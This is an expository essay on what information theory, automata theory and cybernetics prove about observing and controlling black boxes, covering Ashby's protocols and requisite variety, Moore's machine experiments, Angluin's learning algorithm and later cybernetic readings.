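# Limits of observing and controlling opaque systems: information-theoretic and cybernetic views

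## States, information and the closed box

An opaque system is one whose internal state an observer must infer from its inputs and outputs. A brain is opaque to a neurologist who can observe only the patient's speech, and a large neural network is opaque to most of its users. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and engineers have proved theorems about how much an outsider can learn about such a system and how far an outsider can control it. These theorems come from cybernetics, which studies control and communication in machines and living things; information theory, the mathematics of messages; automata theory, which studies abstract machines that move between discrete states; and control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats.

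Much of their common vocabulary dates from between 1948 and 1956. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gave engineers a measure of information that depends only on the set of messages the sender might have chosen from, regardless of what a message means. *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) named a science of control and communication after the Greek word for a steersman. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, recounts that both ideas came out of communication engineering and that cybernetics generalised them. The textbook that did most to set out the problem of the closed box was *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. He wrote it for biologists and psychologists, assumed no mathematics beyond elementary algebra, and hoped that the subject would help doctors restore normal function in patients "of fearful complexity".

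### The box and its record

In the engineer's version of the problem, he receives a sealed box with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltage he likes, and output terminals, where he may observe what he can. He has to work out what he can about the contents. Ashby reports that this sometimes happened in practice. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

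A black box is a system that an observer knows only through a record of its inputs and outputs. The input is whatever the experimenter does to the box, and the output is whatever he records of its behaviour. Someone could act on any real system, and be affected by it, in indefinitely many ways, so the experimenter has to choose which inputs and outputs to include before he starts, and what he can find out depends on that choice.

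Ashby called the dated record a protocol. For a box that has fallen out of a flying saucer, the protocol might start by recording that at 11.18 the experimenter did nothing and the box hummed at 240 cycles per second, and that at 11.19 he pushed a switch and the note rose to 480. Ashby concluded that everything an experimenter can know about a black box is already in the protocol and can be obtained only by re-coding it.

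Re-coding can achieve a good deal. In one of Ashby's examples a box has two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j, and the protocol is seventeen entries long. Sorting its sixteen transitions by input and preceding output gives this table of what came next:

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | no record | h | f |

Every case that occurred more than once had the same outcome each time, so the experimenter can drop the protocol and keep the table. The only empty cell is the one for g under input β. The box showed g only at the start, under input α, and no transition in the table leads back to g, so the experimenter cannot return to it and try β.

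In other boxes, the same input after the same output can lead to different results. The experimenter can then settle for statistical regularities, or he can suspect that he has left out a relevant variable. In Ashby's example, a chemist finds a reaction erratic until he takes traces of chloride into account, after which it becomes perfectly regular. The chloride was part of the system's condition, which is called its "state".

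Ashby defined a state loosely, as any well-defined condition that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. The later theory needs a stricter definition, in which a system's state is what one must know about it now, besides its future inputs, to predict what it does next. Two coins on a table have four states: HH, HT, TH and TT, where H is heads, T is tails and the left-hand coin comes first. Ashby imagines a small niece who rearranges them by fixed preferences, changing HH to TH, HT to TT and TT to HH, and leaving TH alone. Anyone who knows her rule and the present state can predict every later position. If an observer sees only the left-hand coin and it shows heads, he can predict that the next move will turn it to tails, but not what the move after that will do, because that depends on the right-hand coin.

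### Three questions about one box

An invented box can illustrate the remaining terms. Its state consists of two bits, so it is in one of four states: 00, 01, 10 or 11. A lamp on the outside lights when the first bit is 1, and the second bit does not affect it. The observer has no reason to favour any state, so treats all four as equally likely.

People ask three different questions about such a box, often without separating them. Identification means working out the mechanism, which consists of the rule by which the state changes and how the output depends on the state. Observation means working out which state the box is in, usually assuming the mechanism is known. Control concerns what the box can be made to do. Ashby's examples include all three. A clinician who tests a patient with aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) and tries to deduce what has gone wrong inside is attempting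 identification. A theorist who knows a machine's rule but cannot see its state has an observation problem. A child who learns to open a door by its handle has acquired control without seeing the mechanism that links handle and latch.

Adding a button to the lamp box shows that success at one of these tasks implies little about the others. If pressing the button swaps the two bits, an observer who knows this can learn both by reading the lamp before and after a press. He still has almost no control, since a box in 00 stays there however often he presses. If pressing instead sets both bits to 1, he can drive the box to 11 without looking at the lamp, but the press erases the original second bit, which the lamp never showed. Identification can fail even when the observer knows the state exactly. If the box starts in 11, the lamp stays lit after every press under either rule, so he cannot tell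 which rule the box follows.

A model can likewise predict a system's output without identifying its internal structure. In the preface to the second edition of his book, in 1961, Wiener contrasted the black box with what he called a white box, a network built to a known plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. He described how to make an assembly of white boxes imitate a black box. The engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of simple white boxes, multiplies the output of each white box by that of the black box, and averages the product over time. The averages determine how much of each white box to include in the assembly. Wiener wrote that the finished assembly is an operational equivalent of the black box, though its internal structure "may be vastly different". An engineer can therefore use it as a working substitute, but its structure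 is not reliable evidence of what is in the original box.

### Counting what the lamp reveals

Ashby measures possibilities by variety, which is either the number of distinguishable elements in a set or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. The lamp box has a variety of four states, or 2 bits. Shannon had preferred the logarithm because it matches how engineers want to describe storage. Adding a two-position relay to a bank of relays doubles its number of possible states, but engineers want to say that it adds one unit of storage. The logarithm rises by one bit with each relay, so N relays store N bits.

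The number of distinguishable states can depend on the observer. A signaller with two semaphore arms, each of which can take eight positions, can make 64 combinations. An observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36, because "left up, right down" looks the same as "left down, right up". Ashby concluded that variety is not an intrinsic property of a set, and that anyone who states a figure for it may also have to specify the observer.

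The distant observer in effect sorts the signaller's 64 combinations into 36 groups. This sorting is a partition, which divides a set of situations into groups whose members an observer cannot tell apart. For someone watching the lamp, the four states fall into two groups, {00, 01} when the lamp is dark and {10, 11} when it is lit. A better-informed observer has a finer partition. Someone who could see both bits would have four groups of one state each, and someone who could not see even the lamp would have one group of four.

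Variety counts possibilities and ignores how probable they are. Entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, takes the probabilities into account. If a variable S takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H(S) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

With four equally likely states, each p is ¼ and the entropy is 2 bits, the same as the variety. When the probabilities are unequal, the entropy is lower than the variety. If the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 had probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the variety would still be 2 bits but the entropy would be only 1.75 bits, because an observer would already have a fair idea of the box's likely state.

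Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the drop in entropy that comes from learning the second variable:

I(S; L) = H(S) − H(S | L).

Here S is the state, L is the lamp, and H(S | L) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains after the observer sees the lamp. When the states are equally likely, two remain possible whether the lamp is lit or dark, so the lamp reveals 1 of the state's 2 bits and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. With the uneven odds, it reveals only about 0.81 of the 1.75 bits, because it is dark three times out of four and so is easier to predict.

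These quantities are properties of a set of possibilities and an observer, not of a single signal. Ashby gives the example of two prisoners of war, held by different countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoners report that they are well, slightly ill or seriously ill, so the first wife learns something about her husband's health. The other country allows only the one sentence, so the second wife learns only that her husband is alive.

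### What processing cannot add

An observer who finds 1 bit too little may hope to get more by analysing the lamp harder. The data-processing inequality rules this out. Let Z be anything that someone computes from L alone, with or without some dice-throwing of his own along the way. Then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; L).

Processing an observation cannot add information about its source. The states 10 and 11 both light the lamp, so no analysis of a lit lamp can tell them apart. Suppose a machine prints "11" whenever the lamp is lit and "00" whenever it is dark. The printout has two digits, but it still carries only the lamp's 1 bit about the state. It is right half the time, and no machine working from the same observation can do better.

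The inequality applies only to processing what has already been observed. Pressing the button that swaps the bits and looking again is a new observation, and it supplies the missing bit. If the observer already knew that the second bit always copied the first, one look at the lamp would reveal the whole state, but then only two states were ever possible and there was only 1 bit to find. The inequality also doesn't account for effort, and a computation that adds no information can still make an unreadable record readable.

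Ashby had a version of the same idea that counts states instead of using probabilities. Suppose a rule turns A into B, B into C, and leaves C alone. A string that contains all three letters will have only two distinct letters after the rule is applied once, and one after it is applied twice. Under any rule that gives each state exactly one successor, states can merge but not split, so variety, the number of distinct states, cannot increase.

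The niece's coins show how this both helps and limits an observer. From HT her rule leads to TT, then HH, then TH, where it stops, and every other starting position lies somewhere along that path. After three moves the coins therefore show TH whatever they showed at first. Somebody who knows the rule can say with certainty how the coins lie now without ever having seen them, but their present position no longer gives any information about the original one. This depends on the rule being determinate. If she sometimes tossed a coin instead of placing it, one state could lead to several, and the observer's uncertainty about the present could grow.

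### Opaque to whom

Ashby claimed that black-box theory applies to everyday objects as well as to rare cases like sealed bomb-sights. In his words, "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes", and people have been handling them all their lives. A bicycle rider can see every link between pedal and wheel, but not the forces between atoms that hold the metal together. A child learns to ride knowing only that pressing the pedals turns the wheels. On this view, black-box theory is the theory of real objects, with attention to what information reaches the observer from the object and how it gets there.

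Ashby's claim is better read as a statement about access, because as a classification it would fit everything and so be useless for telling systems apart. Ryan makes the same complaint about the word "system", which on the usual definition covers almost everything larger than an electron and is uninformative until someone qualifies it. Opacity depends on the system, the list of inputs and outputs, and what the observer can distinguish. The lamp box, for example, is opaque to someone who may look only once, but becomes transparent if they may also press the swapping button and look again.

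Later results differ in which question they address and in what they assume the observer already knows. Edward Moore's 1956 theorems on what experiments can establish about a closed box concern identification and observation. Ashby's law of requisite variety, on how much variety a regulator needs, concerns control. From 1960, control theorists studied observation and control side by side, for systems whose equations they already had. Later researchers returned to observation, studying how outputs conceal a system's state, and between 2000 and 2010 others worked out how many bits control requires. Machine learning has since reopened all three questions. Researchers who have access to every number inside a network now work on identification, as do testers who see only its answers. Steering language models is a control problem, and people who supervise AI agents have to both observe and control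 them with limited attention.

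## 1956: what experiments on a closed box can establish

In 1956, Ashby devoted a chapter of his textbook to experiments on closed boxes, and asked which properties of a box's contents they can reveal and which they never can. The same year, Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, answered part of that question with theorems in his paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. He borrowed the German word for "thought" from physics to make clear that his experiments were conceptual.

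### From a record to a mechanism

Ashby's experimenter begins with no knowledge of the box, so he has no reason to prefer one way of working the switches to another. Ashby concluded that the experimenter needs no skill at this stage and might as well choose inputs by throwing a die. The experimenter can do better only if he has met boxes of the same class before. This exception matters later because the ways around Moore's negative results all rely on the experimenter's prior knowledge.

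The experimenter may be unable to run some tests because he cannot return the box to the state they require. Ashby called such states, including g in his protocol, inaccessible. An engineer investigating a new type of enemy mine encounters the problem if he sets the mine off. A psychologist encounters it once his rat has learned a maze, because he cannot make the rat naive again. The psychologist can use another rat because he is studying the species, but an experimenter with a single box cannot replace it. He must either find a new input that leads back to g or study only the states he can revisit.

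Even a complete table of the box's behaviour does not determine how it is built. Shannon had shown that indefinitely many relay networks can produce any given behaviour. Ashby's example is a circuit that must conduct only when two relays are energised. Two contacts in series will do this, and so will any number of more elaborate arrangements. Whether two parts count as connected also depends on the inputs and outputs the experimenter chooses. Two parts of a radio joined by an insulator are connected in a mechanical test but not in an electrical one.

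Boxes that work on different physical principles can behave identically. Ashby described a shaft that turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid, and a circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If the electrical values match the mechanical ones and both systems start from rest, any sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. With the middle parts covered, an observer could not tell the systems apart, however many tests they ran. Engineers use this equivalence when they build a circuit to find out how a machine will behave.

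Ashby calls two machines with discrete states isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of the states turns one machine's table into the other's. Assuming that the outputs show the box's whole state, he concluded that the experimenter's table identifies the mechanism "up to an isomorphism".

An observer can miss part of a machine's state even when its behaviour looks perfectly regular to him. Ashby gives a machine with five states, in which a goes to e, c goes to a, d goes to b, and both b and e stay where they are. Suppose one observer cannot tell a from d, or b from e. He sees a regular machine with three states, because a goes to e and d goes to b, which look the same to him. A second observer can tell only whether the machine is in the group {a, b, c} or the group {d, e}. He finds that the first group sometimes leads to the second and sometimes does not. He can take this irregularity as a sign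 that he is missing something, as Ashby's chemist did, but the first observer has no such sign.

### Memory as a symptom

Apparent memory can also be a sign that part of a system is unobserved. Ashby imagined a box with two parts, A and Z, that respond to the same input. A performs a distinctive behaviour exactly when the input is α and Z is in condition y, and Z is in that condition exactly when the previous input was μ. An observer who sees both parts can predict the behaviour from present conditions alone, so he reports that the box has no memory. A second observer, who cannot see Z, is unable to predict the behaviour from the present input and the condition of A. He finds that it appears whenever α follows μ, so he reports that the box has memory.

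Ashby did not side with either observer, because the two are describing different systems. He defined memory as "a relation between a system and an observer". In a digital calculator, for example, a spot on a magnetic tape that an operator magnetised ten minutes earlier may determine whether the machine prints a 1 or a 2. Someone who can see the tape can predict the digit without knowing what the operator did.

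The second observer's method depends on an exact correspondence between the past input and the hidden condition. If some other input also put Z into condition y, an observer looking back for μ would miss some cases. An observer generally needs at least n observations of a system with n degrees of freedom, a result Ashby leaves as an exercise. Control theorists later found an exact test for linear systems.

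### Moore's four-state machine

Moore studied machines with a finite number of states, inputs and outputs, in which the present state alone determines the present output. He first supposed that the experimenter has the machine's full table and lacks only its state. His best-known example has four states:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
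| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

If an experimenter knows that the machine started in one of two particular states, some experiment will always show which one. The first output distinguishes q4 from the rest. Input 0 separates q2 from q1 and q3, because it takes q2 to a state that shows 0 and the other two to a state that shows 1. Input 1 separates q3 from q1 and q2 in the same way.

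An experimenter who knows only that the machine started in one of its four states may be unable to determine which one. Suppose it started in q1. If the first input is 0, the machine goes to q4, as it would have from q3, and the later outputs are the same in both cases. If the first input is 1, it goes to q3, as it would have from q2, and the later outputs again match. Every experiment must begin with one of these two inputs, so no single experiment can establish that the machine started in q1.

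If the four starting states are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. An experiment that begins with input 0 sorts the states into the groups {q1, q3}, {q2} and {q4}, which gives 1.5 bits, and no later input can add to that. An experiment that begins with 1 also gives 1.5 bits, but from a different partition. Either way, half a bit is lost, and the experimenter's best guess about the starting state is right three times in four.

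The difficulty disappears if the experimenter has a second copy of the machine in the same unknown state. He can then put 0 into one and 1 into the other, and the two results together identify the starting state. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* calls such procedures multiple experiments, a term that also covers resetting one machine and running it again. Moore's result applies to an experimenter who has one copy and cannot reset it.

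Physicists noticed a resemblance to quantum mechanics, where accurately measuring a particle's position spoils knowledge of its momentum. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes a line of work that treats Moore's machine as a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. It summarises the main conclusion of that work as the impossibility of determining an automaton's initial state. This is too strong as a general statement, since the lamp box whose button swaps its two bits is a counterexample. The resemblance is also limited, because a second copy of Moore's machine in the same state lets an experimenter determine that state, whereas physicists who prepare many particles identically still find a spread in both position and momentum.

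### Finding the present state

Finding the current state of Moore's machine is much easier and takes only one input of 0. If the output was 0 and becomes 1, the machine is in q4. If it was 0 and stays 0, the machine is in q1, and if it was 1 and becomes 0, the machine is in q2. As with the niece's coins, merging can keep the observer from learning which state the machine was in before, but the observer can still find out which state it is in now.

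Moore proved that if a machine has n states, all distinguishable, and the experimenter knows its table, he can determine which state it is in at the end of some experiment of length at most n(n − 1)/2, where length is the number of outputs he reads. The experimenter keeps a list of the states the machine could be in now. While at least two candidates remain, he can choose inputs that make two of them produce different outputs, and the result rules out at least one of them. Other candidates may lead to the same state along the way, which also shortens the list. He continues until one candidate is left.

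Anatolii Karatsuba, a student at Moscow State University, found the exact limit in 1957 and published it in 1960. He showed that (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 readings are always enough if the experimenter can choose each input based on the outputs so far, and that some machines need that many. For ten states, this reduces Moore's 45 readings to 37. For four states, the formula gives four, though Moore's machine needs only two.

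Finding a machine's starting state, where that is possible, can take far longer than finding its final state. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the fixed sequence of inputs needed for a machine with n states can be roughly 3 to the power n/6 inputs long when n is large. For 120 states that is about 3.5 billion inputs, while Karatsuba's limit for finding the final state is 7,022 readings.

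The same article reports that, for almost all machines, an experimenter can get from an unknown state to a known one with fewer than 5 log_p n inputs, where n is the number of states and p is the number of outputs. With 1,024 states and two outputs, that is fewer than 50 inputs, compared with more than 520,000 in the worst case. "Almost all" refers to a count of possible tables, but designers don't choose tables at random, and some machines, such as locks, are deliberately untypical.

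### When the table is unknown

Moore's main negative theorem concerns identification, where the experimenter no longer knows the mechanism in advance. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, including a multiple experiment, there is another machine that would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart.

Suppose the longest run in the experiment had 1,000 inputs. The second machine can be built from 1,001 layers, each a copy of the original machine's states. Each input moves it down one layer, and it otherwise follows the original rule. It will match the original throughout the experiment, but after the last layer it can do anything. For example, if a lamp has stayed lit through 1,000 button presses, the box may have only one state, or it may count presses and turn the lamp off at the next one.

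According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can decipher every machine when the number of states is unknown, although an algorithm can decipher a large share of them. An experimenter could therefore be right about most machines without having proof that he is right about a particular one.

The theorem lets him establish only a minimum for a box's complexity. For example, if the two coins of Ashby's niece start as HT, an observer who sees only the left-hand coin records H, T, H, T, T. The first T leads to H and the second leads to T, so at least two states must produce the output T. The two Hs must also come from different states, because they lead to these two different Ts. These five readings therefore rule out every determinate machine with fewer than four states, and four is the true number. But no continuation of the record could rule out a machine with five or more states,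 so the record can't establish a maximum. The same limit applies when evaluators test AI models from outside.

Even endless testing would not settle every question about a machine's internal structure. Calude and colleagues describe a machine with two states that both show 0 and never change. A machine with one state that always shows 0 behaves identically, so no experiment could reveal that the first machine has a second state. They also give two ten-state machines in which every state of one has a partner in the other with the same future outputs. Yet no matching of the states, in either direction, preserves the transitions between states.

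Behaviour does determine the smallest machine that produces it. Calude and colleagues construct this machine by merging all the states that no experiment can tell apart. They proved that any other machine with the same behaviour and equally few states is the same machine with its states renamed. Ashby's "up to an isomorphism" thus also holds for boxes with hidden states, but only for the minimal machine. The real box may contain any number of extra states that make no difference to its output.

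### What a limit on size buys

Moore's negative theorem assumes no limit on the number of states the box may have. If the experimenter knows that it has at most n, the layered construction eventually exceeds that limit, and identification becomes possible again. Moore proved this for machines in which every state can be reached from every other, so that no experiment can trap the machine in a subset of its states. A long enough experiment will then distinguish the machine from all others of its size, except those that differ only in the names of their states.

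The number of candidates is enormous even for small machines. Suppose that a machine has n states, k inputs and p outputs, and gives an output with each move. Its table has nk entries, and each entry specifies one of n next states and one of p outputs, so there are

(np)ⁿᵏ

possible tables. With ten states, ten inputs and two outputs, this is 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰. Many of these tables differ only in the names of the states, but dividing by the 10! ways of naming them still leaves more than 10¹²³.

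A large number of candidates does not by itself require a large number of tests, although people often cite numbers like this to show that identification is hopeless. If every reading halved the list, about 410 readings would be enough. No experiment can reliably identify the right candidate with many fewer, because each reading has only two possible values and so supplies at most 1 bit.

Experiments can become very long when the machine's outputs don't let the experimenter halve the list of possible machines. Consider a combination lock with ten states and ten digits, which opens after nine correct digits in a row and goes back to the start after any mistake. Until it opens, every output is the same. An experimenter who knows that the lock has only ten states is guaranteed to finish, but in the worst case he needs at least a billion digits, because there are a billion possible combinations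 and each new digit completes at most one of them.

In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), the computer scientist Dana Angluin gave a fast method of learning such machines when the learner has extra help. The learner can ask two kinds of question. It can choose a sequence of inputs and ask how the machine responds to it from its initial state. It can also propose a complete machine and ask a teacher whether the proposal is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a sequence on which it fails.

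Angluin's algorithm, L*, records its results in a table. Each row stands for an input sequence that takes the machine from its start to some state, and each column for a further sequence that tests that state. Rows with different results must belong to different states. The learner keeps asking questions until extending any row's sequence by one input gives the same results as an existing row. It then treats each distinct row as a state and proposes the resulting machine. Each counterexample reveals at least one missed state, so the learner reaches the minimal machine after at most n proposals. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of inputs and the length of the longest counterexample.

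Angluin's method works on the combination lock because the teacher reveals the combination. If the learner proposes a machine that never opens, the only counterexamples are sequences that open the lock. Her theorem shows that a learner needs little experimenting if he can find out where his model is wrong, but it doesn't explain how he would find that out from a real box.

Vaandrager (2017), in *Model Learning*, credits Peled and colleagues with observing that Angluin's framework can produce models of black-box software and hardware components. A tester can answer the first kind of question by running the component, provided the tester can always return it to its initial state. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such reset. Rivest and Schapire (1994) used that case to motivate their work on inferring a finite automaton from its inputs and outputs, and called their approach only a beginning,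 since real environments need not be deterministic or finite. In a separate paper they showed how to replace the reset with a homing sequence, an experiment of the kind in Moore's positive theorem. Once the robot has identified its current state, it can compare later tests that begin from the same state.

Testers cannot answer the second kind of question from the component alone, but they usually approximate an answer by conformance testing, which checks whether a box behaves like a specified machine. Moore's negative theorem implies that no finite set of tests can confirm this for a box with no known limit on its number of states. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described sets of tests that can confirm it when the tester knows a limit. If the specification has n states and the box has at most m, the tests bring the box to each state in the specification, try every sequence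 of up to m − n + 1 inputs from there, and then check which state the box has reached. Any faulty box with at most m states fails at least one test.

Each extra state that a tester allows for multiplies the number of longest tests by the number of inputs. With ten inputs, allowing for three extra states requires about a thousand times as many tests as allowing for none. The test results cannot supply m, the limit on the number of states, because they give only a minimum. The limit has to come from someone who built the box, looked inside it, or knows how much memory it could hold.

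### Later readings

Cyberneticians drew wider conclusions from these results. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, distinguished trivial machines from non-trivial ones. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. In a non-trivial machine, each input may also change the internal state, so the same input can produce a different output next time. He held that a non-trivial machine's behavior depends on its history and that an outsider cannot work the machine out by analysis, even though its construction determines everything it does.

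Ashby joined the laboratory in the 1960s. Cyberneticians say he made a small device for students there, later known as the Ashby Box, with two switches and two lamps. The students had to work out its rule by operating the switches. Two switches give four inputs and two lamps give four outputs, so if such a box has four internal states, the formula above allows 16¹⁶ tables, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Von Foerster used counts of this kind to argue that even a very simple non-trivial machine cannot be analyzed.

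The counts are correct, but they don't show that the students cannot identify the box. If the students know that it has four states, and can reset it, they can identify its behaviour with a finite set of tests. Each reading of two lamps can supply 2 bits, so a well-designed experiment might need only a few dozen readings. Identification is strictly impossible only if the number of states is unknown, which is Moore's condition. Von Foerster also applied his distinction to schools, which he accused of trying to make pupils trivial by rewarding only the expected answer. The theorems neither support nor undermine this opinion about education.

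The British cybernetician Ranulph Glanville questioned whether opening a box would help. In his 1982 paper *Inside Every White Box There Are Two Black Boxes Trying to Get Out*, he argued that an explanation of how a box works always relies on further parts that the observer also knows only by their behaviour. For Glanville, a box becomes "white" when an observer has a description that works, although its contents are still closed.

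Fields (2016), in *Building the Observer into the System*, gives an everyday example of the regress: anyone who opens a laptop finds sealed components, which contain further components. Looking inside can still be useful. Ashby's two relay networks look identical from outside, but an electrician who lifts the lid can tell them apart without knowing the physics of copper. Glanville's argument shows that no inspection explains everything, but a particular question may need only one layer. With the combination lock, for example, a glance at the mechanism could replace a billion tries.

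Chris Fields tried to derive the closed box from physics. He began from Landauer's principle, which holds that recording a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Fields puts this minimum at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. An observer with finite energy can therefore send and record only finitely many bits, so Fields defined a black box much as Ashby did but required the record to be finite.

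The energy requirement matters little in practice, because one joule would be enough to record more than 10²⁰ bits. The argument uses it to guarantee that the record is finite. Moore's theorem implies that a finite record fits more than one machine, so the conclusion would hold even if recording took no energy, as long as the observer had to stop at some point.

In a second paper, *Decompositional equivalence*, Fields (2018) added the principle that people may divide the world into a system, its surroundings and an observer wherever they like without changing the underlying physical interactions. He argued that an observer therefore cannot use what she receives from the rest of the world to determine where the boundaries within it lie. From this he concluded that she gets no information about the internal structure of what she observes, and that her surroundings as a whole are one black box.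 He also argued that the formalism of quantum theory follows from the two principles.

The step from boundaries to internal structure is open to doubt. The number of states that the outputs require is not a matter of convention, even if someone can redraw a boundary inside the box by convention without changing the outputs. The record of the niece's left-hand coin ruled out every machine with fewer than four states, wherever one drew the line between the coins and the table. Fields can reply that this inference assumes a determinate rule, which the observer has not observed. His argument excludes such assumptions from the start. He reasons that any part of the world may serve as the observer, so one cannot assume that the observer knows anything about the system before observing it.

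Identifying the box depends mainly on that restriction, as it did for Moore. An observer who knows nothing beforehand can never identify a box with certainty. But engineers usually have a circuit diagram, a reset switch or a known limit on the box's memory, and control theorists in the 1960s assumed that they had the system's equations as well.

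## 1956 to 1970: how much variety a regulator needs

Someone who knows exactly how a box works may still be unable to control it, because control also depends on how many different things they can do to it. Ashby worked out a limit of this kind for regulators in the last part of his 1956 textbook. A regulator is the part of a system that keeps an outcome within bounds by responding to disturbances. An animal must keep certain outcomes, such as its blood volume, within limits to survive, and Ashby called these essential variables.

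Ashby contrasted two ways of protecting the variables that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as blood volume. A tortoise's shell stops blows and bites without any information about which is coming. A fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. If he succeeds, his blood volume ends up much as if there had been no duel. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns this second kind of protection.

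### Rows, columns and outcomes

Ashby presented regulation as a game. The disturbances (D) pick a row of a table. The regulator (R) sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column cross is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

To get a every time, R can answer 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could force b or c as reliably. Ashby inferred that regulation and control are closely related, because if a controller names a target and R obeys, the controller decides the outcome whatever D does.

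Most tables are less favourable to R. To find a general limit, Ashby set aside tables in which an outcome occurs twice in the same column, because R could then sometimes keep the same response when the disturbance changed. Under this no-repetition condition, a fixed response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. His example has nine disturbances and three responses. With γ as the first column, the three k's lie on a diagonal:

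| | γ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

Suppose R tries to produce as few different outcomes as possible. It can get k from the first three rows by playing γ, α and β in turn, but no column contains a second k, so the fourth row must add a new outcome. Any outcome occurs at most once in each of the three columns, so it can cover at most three rows, and nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes cannot be less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

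With variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Here nine disturbances have a variety of 3.17 bits and three responses have 1.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits remain in the outcomes. Ashby's summary was that only variety in R's play "can destroy variety" in the outcomes.

R may be unable to reach this minimum. In the nine-row table, no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so each of these rows leads to a different outcome. The best R can do is five outcomes, for example k, b, c, h and j. Having three responses is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reducing nine possibilities to three.

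### The regulator as a channel

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that keep arriving with different probabilities. If E is the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R | D) − H(R).

H(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbance. H(R) is the uncertainty about the regulator's response when the disturbance is unknown, and H(R | D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains when the disturbance is known. H(R | D) is zero if the regulator follows a fixed rule and positive if it acts partly at random.

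In his proof, Ashby replaced the no-repetition condition with the assumption that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R). The joint uncertainty of disturbance and response is H(D) + H(R | D), which equals H(R) + H(D | R). By the assumption, this is at most H(R) + H(E | R), the joint uncertainty of response and outcome, which is at most H(R) + H(E). Subtracting H(R) gives the law.

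The difference H(R) − H(R | D) is the mutual information between disturbance and response, so a regulator can remove no more uncertainty than its responses carry information about the disturbance. Suppose the nine disturbances are equally likely and R uses its three responses equally often. If R follows a fixed rule for responding to each disturbance, H(R | D) is zero and at least 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome. If R picks responses at random, regardless of the disturbance, H(R | D) is also 1.58 bits, so varying its responses removes no uncertainty and the minimum rises to the full 3.17 bits.

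Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication, and he linked this to Shannon's tenth theorem. In Shannon's problem, noise corrupts a message and a second channel carries corrections to the receiver. If one binary digit in a hundred arrives wrong, the receiver is missing 0.081 bits of information per digit, and the correction channel must carry at least that much to remove the errors. In Ashby's version, the disturbance is the noise and the regulator is the correction channel. The message has zero entropy because a regulator's aim is to "transmit" constancy.

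Shannon also proved that a correction channel with enough capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. Ashby's law includes no similar guarantee for control, because the table may not contain the right outcome.

### Which disturbances count

Under the law, a regulator can have fewer states than the system it regulates, as one of Ashby's exercises shows. A butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these drinks to please whoever comes, because sherry suits both Mr A and Mr C, and gin suits Mrs B.

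The exercise breaks the no-repetition condition because the sherry column contains "pleased" twice. Ashby extended the law to such cases by showing that if each outcome in a column occurs k times, the minimum falls by log₂ k bits. The entropy form has a similar correction. The correction discounts differences between disturbances that don't affect the outcome. For example, if the fencer's opponent may wear a red or a blue jacket, the number of possible disturbances doubles, but so does k, so the fencer needs no extra parries.

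Few people can write out the whole table for a real system, but they can sometimes reason backwards from successful control. Ashby described a ship whose bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. These controls carry about 6.3 bits per second. If they are normally enough to keep the ship safe, the variety in the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it cannot normally exceed that rate, however complicated the sea is.

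Many writers state the law more strongly than Ashby did. According to the introduction to a reprint of his *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety* (1968), many references to the law distort it or have little connection to what he wrote. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, take it to mean that regulator and system have similar amounts of variety, and warn against a regulator with many more states than the system. Ashby's inequality sets only a minimum, so extra variety does no harm as long as the regulator can still select the right response.

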